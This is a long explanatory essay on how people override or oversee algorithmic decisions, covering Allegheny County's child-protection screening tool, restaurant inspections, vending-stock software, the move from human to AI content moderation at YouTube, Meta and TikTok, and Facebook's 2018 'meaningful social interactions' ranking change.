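To judge whether staff override the right decisions, an evaluator needs to know which of the system's outputs were wrong, and the staff must not have known this when they decided whether to override them. A computer fault at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania created a record of such cases.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, takes calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect a child is being neglected. A screener decides whether to "screen in" each call, meaning send a caseworker to visit the family and investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of facts from county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. One of its models estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home,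 and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the family. If the removal score reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that many scores had been wrong because database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have produced.

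Suppose two calls both receive a score of 13. The first score is right, but the second should have been 18, because the software missed the mother's earlier contacts with the agency. A screener who followed the tool would be equally likely to investigate either family. Researchers call an accident like this a natural experiment because it varies what they want to study without their intervention. They could not ethically have given false scores to people deciding about real children.

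Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed. They also resisted some scores that were too high, though less clearly. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake.

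The screeners knew what the caller had alleged, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. They could therefore judge the family from other information without having to suspect the score, which protects well against automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that overriding the scores had not led them to it. The overrides helped some families, but the tool kept producing wrong scores.

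### What the accident cannot show

A later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed 10,946 calls made after the tool was introduced. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, though most errors were small. Of the 2,849 calls that should have had the mandatory label, 1,958 lacked it.

Only 41 calls had the label by mistake, so a rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 72%, and the apparent resistance to false labels could be chance. In the reanalysis, screeners even seemed to investigate wrongly labelled families more often than similar families without the label, and those investigations seemed less likely to end in help for the family. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged screeners from closing these calls.

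The larger difficulty is that the fault did not affect families at random. It probably lowered the scores of families with troubled histories, since a query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing for a family with no record. When Fogliato and colleagues compared calls with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. If staff had only been correcting the error, the odds would have been equal. These families were probably in more danger than the correct score indicated, and some of the gap between 60% and 30% must reflect that danger.

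The finding that screeners did not blindly follow the score still holds despite this objection. Some evidence also still suggests that they chose well, because after an investigation the agency was more likely to offer services to the families whose scores had been too low. But this check is impossible for the families whom screeners turned away, since no caseworker visited them.

### Racial gaps

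Overrides can also introduce prejudice. At this hotline, screeners' decisions were less unequal than the score's would have been, as two analyses found:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Calls involving a Black child investigated | Other calls investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
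| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The score alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The figures for children come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which reran an earlier study after the county sent better data. In that analysis, following the score alone would also have meant investigating more children in total than staff did, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Fogliato and colleagues, whose figures are for calls, kept the total constant and still found a larger racial gap under the score alone.

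Screeners therefore kept the tool from widening the gap, but in these figures they hardly narrowed the existing gap. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," Stapleton said in a news investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) reached a different conclusion using a longer run of data. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, they examined calls from 2010 to 2020 and found that the racial gap in investigations, initially 11 points, fell by 3.3 points after the tool arrived. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be welcome. The data from Fogliato and colleagues show a similar pattern for the riskiest families, but are too imprecise to settle the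 matter.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mainly among high-risk calls, where the tool restrains staff most because it recommends an investigation by default. Screeners also came to differ less from one another. If they are right, the default may have limited the inequality in screeners' own judgement, while overrides limited the inequality in the score.

Evidence from other counties is mixed. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that, in earlier research on tools used later in the process, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties of one state, while disparities shrank in others. The paper's own study used a technical limit in a western county that let teams see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk families,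 and the effect faded over time.

### When the score left something out

The hotline fault shows how staff treated bad scores, but not whether their response made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a similar score in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report of maltreatment and decided whether to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children, and for a randomly chosen group of them, the team could also consult the score, which predicted removal from home. The researchers then counted hospital visits of kinds associated with abuse and neglect.

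Children whose teams had the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores.

The score summarised a family's history and took no account of the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that having this summary let teams pay more attention to what had changed at home. A first report of something serious might justify a visit when a trivial complaint about a family with a long record might not. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but this was not tested directly, because no group of families had their cases decided by the score alone. Teams with the score also investigated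 fewer low-scoring Black children, although Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

Most research on overrides is less favorable to staff. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both public servants and laypeople tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges chose no better than chance.

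*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in a large American city where restaurant inspectors could reach only about 40% of the places they were supposed to visit. Each inspector first listed restaurants in the order they meant to inspect them. The city then added restaurants chosen by two algorithms and shuffled the list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also used data from the review site Yelp.

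The city gave each violation one, two or five points according to its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those from either algorithm averaged about five points more, equal to one extra serious violation. Yet inspectors visited 58% of their own choices and fewer than 30% of those that only one algorithm had picked.

The reason inspectors gave most often for overriding the algorithms was distance, which the algorithms ignored, but they often travelled past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. Their choices also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue, popular or especially dangerous restaurants. They seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as a suspicion of older businesses. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), accepts that inspectors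 were partly pursuing other aims, but still finds no improvement in outcomes.

Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the rest were. Past violations may also reflect an inspector's strictness as much as a kitchen's dirtiness. Even so, the inspectors had less new information than the hotline screeners. A screener has just learned something about the family that the score does not include, whereas an inspector choosing where to go has not yet seen the kitchen. Many inspectors had years of experience, but without new information they had little basis for correcting the algorithm.

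### A limit of two

An employer can also change how staff choose their overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, where software decides how much of each product to stock. One group could not change the software's decisions, another could change them freely, and the third could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

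| Rule | Change in stock | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | no harm found |

The limited group kept about two-thirds of the saving in stock without losing sales, because its workers picked better products to override. For example, a worker might doubt the software's quantities for five products, where reducing each one would change profit by +6, +4, −1, −2 and −3 respectively. Reducing all five would raise profit by 4, but with a limit of two, a worker who chose the best two would raise it by 10.

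The limit helps only if the worker can tell strong doubts from weak ones. Acting on two of the five doubts at random would gain 1.6 on average, less than acting on all five. That may be why experienced workers benefited most from the limit. A limit also does harm when most doubts are sound, because it blocks good corrections.

The vending workers could compare all the products in one machine before choosing, but staff who handle cases one by one have to guess what will come later. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models this problem for caseworkers in homelessness services who can use a fixed number of overrides in a given period. The best policy is to use an override only when the gain exceeds the expected value of saving it. Suppose a caseworker has one override and two cases left, and each case has a 90% chance of offering a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of offering a gain of 20. Saving the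 override for the second case gains 2.9 on average, so the caseworker should not use it on a first case that offers 1.

Under the policy, the household in that first case goes without help. A strict limit would be hard to defend in an ambulance service, where a dispatcher who had used both overrides would have to send the next exhausted crew. The service could instead leave overrides unlimited and ask dispatchers to mark the two they were surest about on each shift. That would encourage the same comparison without blocking any overrides, although the vending experiment did not test it.

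### Wrong outputs and wrong objectives

The hotline screeners caught miscalculated scores, and anyone with the full records could calculate the correct ones afterwards. When a system's objective omits a harm, there is no corrected score to compare with the one on the screen. Even if every query had worked, the tool would still have predicted removals and repeat reports, which are proxies for danger to a child and don't measure whether an investigation would help.

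A screener might close a high-scoring call because the family needs help with rent and an investigation would frighten them away from asking for it. That screener is disagreeing with the score's objective, so the override may look like a mistake when it is measured against the score's own target. Stapleton and colleagues compare such measurements to judging players at a game "they are not actually playing". The measurements are also fragile. In Stapleton and colleagues' first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate.

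The Colorado trial comes closest to testing whether staff can make up for a flawed objective, because it judged them by injuries, which the score was not built to predict. Grimon and Mills think teams may have considered how much a visit would help as well as how great the risk was. The vending experiment cannot address the question because it measured stock and sales. A worker who reduced the number of water crates to protect an injured back would have counted as a poor supervisor of the software if sales fell.

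## Content moderation with fewer people

Social media companies use software to find posts that break their rules, and pay content moderators to check what it finds. In 2020 the companies sent many moderators home at short notice because of the pandemic. Since 2025, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have been replacing moderators with AI.

### How a video comes down

Suppose a woman posts a video about recovering from self-harm, and her old scars are visible. Normally, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), a *classifier* (a program trained to recognise content that may break a rule) sends the video to a human reviewer. Viewers can also report it by choosing a reason from a list (Google, *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*). If the reviewer finds a violation, YouTube removes or restricts the video, emails the woman and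 usually lets her appeal.

YouTube also uses reviewers' answers to train the classifier. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that the software wrongly flagged. A moderator who notices that the classifier keeps labeling old scars as fresh wounds can therefore correct it a little by reviewing those videos accurately.

The moderator decides only whether the video breaks the rule. If the rule bans all images of scars, and the moderator thinks this is cruel to people in recovery, neither decision expresses that objection. Clearing the video counts as a mistake, and removing it trains the classifier to remove more like it. The ban is an omitted harm, so the moderator has to raise it elsewhere, perhaps with a team leader or the staff who write the rules.

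Outsiders cannot easily tell how far such an objection gets. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that experts write the policies, train the models and watch for unexpected changes in accuracy. Meta promises there to seek feedback from regulators, outside experts and the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, but does not mention a way for moderators to raise objections. Many moderators work for contractors such as Accenture, so their objections may have to pass through an employer that wants to keep Meta's business.

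### The reviewer shortage of 2020

With too few reviewers, YouTube let its software remove many videos that nobody had reviewed. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy. To soften the effect, it mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a creator's account, for videos removed without human review.

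The counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and YouTube's own account confirms the percentages.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

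Tubefilter (2020) puts the first quarter's removals at 6.1 million, which would mean that removals slightly less than doubled. YouTube's statement that they more than doubled fits the lower first-quarter figure.

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which is roughly the lowest error rate that fits the data. If the appealed videos had been typical, half of all removals, or 5.7 million, would have been wrong. They were probably not typical, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. But creators who had received no strike had less reason to appeal, even with a good case. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between 1.4% and 50%. YouTube evidently thought it was too high. By September it was bringing moderators back, and its product chief, Neal Mohan, conceded that the machines were less precise than people, as Tubefilter reported.

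At Facebook, the shortage had opposite effects on different kinds of content. The company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, its vice-president of integrity explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Between the first and second quarters, the number of these posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram, according to the company's report of the same title (2020). For hate speech, where the software had just improved, the number on Facebook rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million.

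The self-harm figures overstate what moderators had been catching. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. The self-harm count also left out some posts that Facebook had acted on. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company had handled these under its rule on violent and graphic content, and reclassified them after some reviewers returned in September.

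Instagram's figure returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). This would be expected if the lack of reviewers had caused the fall. But the company had meanwhile widened its rule to cover more kinds of graphic self-harm content, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

The shortage also made its own effects harder for the company to measure. Facebook normally estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a rule. It could not do so that quarter for nudity or for violent and graphic content, because it had prioritized removal over measurement. It also could not always offer appeals. Users could still register disagreement, but the company left these complaints out of its appeal figures until 2022. To a manager who judged the software by the number of appeals, it would have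 seemed to improve greatly while fewer people were checking it.

The shortage gives a rough idea of what moderators add when they judge single posts, though only for the software of that time and in a year when people posted about unusual things. We can learn almost nothing from it about what moderators add by objecting to rules, since an objection may take longer than a quarter to change anything.

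The social network X, which cut much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, offers a longer but less clear comparison. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) cites a campaign group's finding that the use of slurs against gay men rose by 58% and against transgender people by 62%. X also readmitted banned accounts and changed its approach to moderation, so nobody can separate the effect of losing the staff from the effects of those changes.

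### Meta's move to AI review

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand much more of its moderation to newer AI systems over the next few years and rely less on contractors. It promised to switch only where the AI had consistently done better than existing methods. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to grant an appeal against a disabled account or report a user to the police.

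Meta reported that in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also described an account takeover that the AI spotted from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. A person looking at each change separately would have thought it harmless.

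By June, language models had taken over half of the requests that people used to review, and Meta planned to raise that to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Insiders complained that the rollout was too fast and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models worked, which Meta disputes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the same report, adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, but the company denies that cost is the reason for the change.

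Fortune (2025) described a plan for AI to replace employees in another part of the process, the assessment of product updates for dangers such as risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some automation was reasonable but warned that pushing it too far would lower the quality of review. The people who make these assessments are launch reviewers, who can object to a feature before it reaches anyone.

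In November 2026 employees described the results to the Guardian. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), bdnews24's summary of the Guardian article. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, only to find that they no longer existed. For a welfare reviewer, that may matter more than the error rate, because a flag is useless if the people who could act on it have gone.

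These are anonymous accounts from people watching colleagues lose their jobs, and they include no error rates. Still, employees are well placed to know which teams have disappeared, and some outside evidence supports what they say. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier monthly rate, but the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may be hearing about more of them because it has become better known.

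Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Its published figures partly support this. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while AI was taking over much of the reviewing.

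### What an average can hide

Meta and its critics could both be right. Suppose moderators make a million decisions and get 10% of them wrong in every language. Of these decisions, 95% are in widely spoken languages and 5% in smaller ones. An AI then replaces the moderators:

| | Decisions | Moderators' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
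| Smaller languages | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but more than twice as many in the smaller languages. The real pattern could be the reverse. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre AI may be a clear improvement in languages that no moderator could read. But a system can cover a language and still judge its content badly, and the published averages do not show how well the AI performs in each language.

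The other average can hide rare harms in the same way. Suppose moderators find 700,000 violations, including 900 of 1,000 posts by people planning suicide. An AI that found 770,000 violations but only 500 of those posts would find 10% more violations overall. The 400 additional suicide posts it missed would be only about 0.05% of the total. In an average, a missed suicide plan and a missed advert for fake trainers each count as one violation, unless somebody weights them differently.

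The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for the missing detail soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that its safeguards may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They urged Meta to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

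A deeper problem is that Meta identifies mistakes by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, who apply its policies. If a policy bans scars, an AI that removes the recovery video has made no mistake by this test. Making the AI more accurate would then make it cause this harm more consistently, as with the tired ambulance crew.

Measuring how much harmful content remains on the platform could help, provided that the measurement does not miss the same posts as the moderation system. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would now also help to estimate prevalence. In the worst case, a model removes the 600 of 1,000 harmful posts that it recognises, then checks a sample of what is left and finds none, although 400 are still up. Meta has not said that it uses one model for both jobs, and it could guard against this error by having people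 label part of the sample.

Human labels are also an imperfect measure. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If such changes can raise the figure by about half, a switch from human to AI labelling could also raise or lower it. Anyone looking for objective drift would need a period in which people and AI label the same posts.

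Software can also fail everywhere at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Human moderators make many mistakes, but thousands of them seldom start making the same one at the same time, and some would probably notice if they did.

### TikTok's 97%

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company defends its shift to AI by pointing out that software already does 97% of its moderation. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

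Even 3% of 188 million is about 5.6 million videos in three months, or some 62,000 a day. That share is also a poor measure of whether moderators are dispensable. The easiest videos to detect, such as copies of one TikTok has already banned, may make up most of the 97%, while the remainder includes those the software could not recognise. A former moderator, Lynda Ouazar, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software lets through. Percentages of removals cannot test her claim because they leave out harmful videos that nobody removes. TikTok could test it by having moderators review a random sample of videos the software had left up and count the serious violations.

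### Working to a score

Moderators look at pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm, accidents and cruelty to animals, according to Ouazar. A Futurism headline says former moderators have sued Facebook, alleging that the work gave them post-traumatic stress disorder. In her article for Futurism, Harrison Dupré writes that critics called Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Africa, a "sweatshop" for its treatment of poorly paid moderators. Lawsuits and press reports show that some moderators have suffered badly, but not how many, or how much of the harm comes from the images and how much from the pace and pay.

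Speed and accuracy targets can affect what moderators report as well as how they feel. Suppose a moderator must judge 500 posts in a seven-hour shift, or about 50 seconds each. Auditors recheck some of her decisions against the written policy and expect 95% to match. She usually scores 96%. About one post in fifty, like the recovery video, breaks the policy but in her view does good. If she leaves all of these up, her score drops to 94%, below her target, and the auditors can't tell her from a colleague who has become careless.

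She could follow the policy and complain about it separately. But in the five minutes it takes to write an explanation, she could review six posts. In an experiment described earlier, people checking carbon figures corrected fewer errors when a correction took more work, even though they had no daily quota. It is easiest for the moderator to remove the videos and write nothing, and her record then shows 96% agreement with a policy she thinks is wrong.

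That record may outlast her job. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, heise online reports. A model trained on the decisions of moderators who kept their doubts about a rule to themselves will learn only the rule.

A platform could give moderators a button that means "correct under the policy, but harmful", and leave it out of their accuracy scores. Forty moderators each marking ten posts a day would produce 400 marks daily, sorted by rule, and each mark would take a few seconds. The policy team might still keep a rule, perhaps for good reasons, but it would know how often moderators thought the rule was hurting people.

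Automation should spare moderators some of the worst material. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that AI can take over, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs count this among the benefits. But the posts that remain may be harder. Suppose four-fifths of the moderator's posts were easy and took 20 seconds each, while the rest took 170, for the average of 50 seconds. If AI takes all the easy ones, she can judge only 148 posts in a shift. Unless her employer changes the quota, she will seem much slower, and she will have even less time to explain what is wrong with a rule.

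### Whether objections change anything

YouTube and Meta both use moderators' ordinary decisions to train their classifiers, so those decisions change the classifiers. In a small example from 2020, people relabelled self-harm posts that an understaffed system had misclassified, although Meta does not say whether it changed the classifier as a result.

There is much less evidence that moderators' objections change the rules. The best-documented influence on Meta's rules comes from an outside body, the Oversight Board. The board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* explains that the board examines how Meta's automated systems work as well as what they did to individual posts. Meta responds publicly to each of the board's recommendations. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326, and had committed to carry out 80% of them or explore whether it could. A commitment to explore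 may lead to nothing, but outsiders can count Meta's commitments and check them later. Meta's integrity reports contain no such count for moderators' objections.

Contract moderators can also lose their jobs when a platform changes supplier. In 2025 the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A minority union sued both companies in September 2026, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those laid off had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The dispute concerns pay, not moderation rules, and the end of the contract is an obvious alternative explanation for the layoffs. But moderators elsewhere who believe the union's claim have a good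 reason to keep quiet about a bad rule.

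## Facebook's 2018 feed ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook, the company now called Meta, began ranking posts in its News Feed by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The order of the feed largely determines how many people see a post. The company's data scientists soon warned that the score rewarded anger, and they spent years proposing changes. Many of them worked on the *integrity team*, whose job was to improve the quality and trustworthiness of posts. They could survey users and run experiments on the feed, which few other welfare reviewers can do, but they had no blocking authority.

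### How a quarrel wins

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised to show people more posts that they would want to discuss with friends and family, and fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research indicating that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz also report a less public motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

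Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff set the points in little more than a month, using surveys of over 69,000 people in five countries. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, earned 5. A comment, message or reshare earned 30 if it was "significant", which for a comment meant roughly five words or more. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures, except for an event RSVP, which they put at 30 points and Metz puts at 15. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

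Each time a user refreshed the feed, Facebook's software gave every available post a single score and sorted the posts by it (Merrill and Oremus, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post, 2021). The score could draw on more than 10,000 signals. A simplified version multiplies the chance of each response by the points assigned to that response, then adds up the results.

Suppose one of Dana's friends posts a photograph of her garden, and another reshares an article that calls cyclists parasites. The software predicts how Dana will respond to each:

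| Dana's response | Points | Garden: chance | Garden: expected points | Article: chance | Article: expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 3% | 0.90 | 6% | 1.80 |
| Total | | | 1.50 | | 2.50 |

The article ranks first, although Dana is eight times as likely to like the garden post. Most of the article's score comes from the chance of a comment, and a long comment is worth 30 points whether it is an insult or a compliment. The article keeps its full score because a friend reshared it. If a stranger had posted it, the 0.3 multiplier would have cut its score to 0.75, and the garden post would have ranked first.

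A component called "downstream MSI" also raised a post's score if the software predicted more comments and reshares as the post passed from person to person. If it predicted that each reshare would earn 40 more points this way, Dana's 3% chance of resharing the article would add another 1.2 to its score.

### What staff and outsiders reported

Facebook tested three strengths of the new score on some of its users before launch. A test like that can show how users respond, but not how publishers will adapt, because publishers have little reason to change their posts for a small part of their audience.

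In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts now spread the most, which gave publishers a reason to produce more of them. A BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles about animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the new ranking formula.

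Facebook's researchers checked the complaint. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. A provocative headline might produce both, so this does not prove that one caused the other, but either way a publisher that wanted traffic would learn to provoke people.

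Political parties had apparently learned the same thing. In an internal report of 1 April 2019, two researchers described what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns by insult may want to blame someone else. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a private firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. The firm's count began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017 and before the new ranking started, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

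If the parties were right, this was objective drift, because comments became a worse proxy for meaningful contact as people learned what kinds of posts drew comments.

### Which fixes Facebook accepted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. The integrity team later focused on downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

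The team then asked to extend the change to other topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and wrote to colleagues afterwards, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She reported that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This meant a fix could go ahead only if it barely lowered MSI, the score that the team was questioning. Quarrels raised the score, so a change that stopped them from spreading would tend to lower it even if the change only benefited users.

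Facebook took longer to settle how much weight to give the "angry" reaction. Emoji reactions had each been worth five likes since 2017, and Facebook cut them all to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. A proposal first circulated that July would have cut some reactions to the value of one like, or to zero. Managers dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. Some staff made a better argument for caution, saying that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

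In 2020 further research showed that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, then cut "angry" to zero around the end of September. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before, according to internal findings that Merrill and Oremus describe. Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement. "Angry" was also rare, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "loves". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added less than 2% as many points as likes and loves combined, which may be why removing them had so little effect on activity. In Dana's feed,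 the article would still have outranked the garden post, 2.0 to 1.5, because of the comments.

The integrity team also found a flaw in Facebook's usual way of demoting a harmful post, which was to halve its score. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still appear at the top of the feed after Facebook halved it.

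### How long the changes took

The table measures each delay from the first dated warning or proposal in the published documents.

| Problem | First dated warning or proposal | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer daily Android users in India | April 2018 | More video in the feed, in 11 countries by the end of September 2018 | 5 months |
| Reshares spreading false content | April 2019 | Downstream MSI reduced for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | about 1 year |
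| Weight of the angry reaction | July 2019 | Weight cut to zero, about the end of September 2020 | 14 months |
| Comments rewarding outrage | November 2018 | Wider tests of giving comments and shares less weight on political posts, August 2021 | 33 months |

A researcher wrote the memo on outrage ten months after the launch, and Facebook announced the wider tests on political posts 43 months after the launch. Facebook fixed a commercial problem fastest. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and adding video is simpler than deciding which political posts people should see. But executives would see a fall in daily users in figures they already watch, whereas the integrity team had to persuade them that outrage was a problem.

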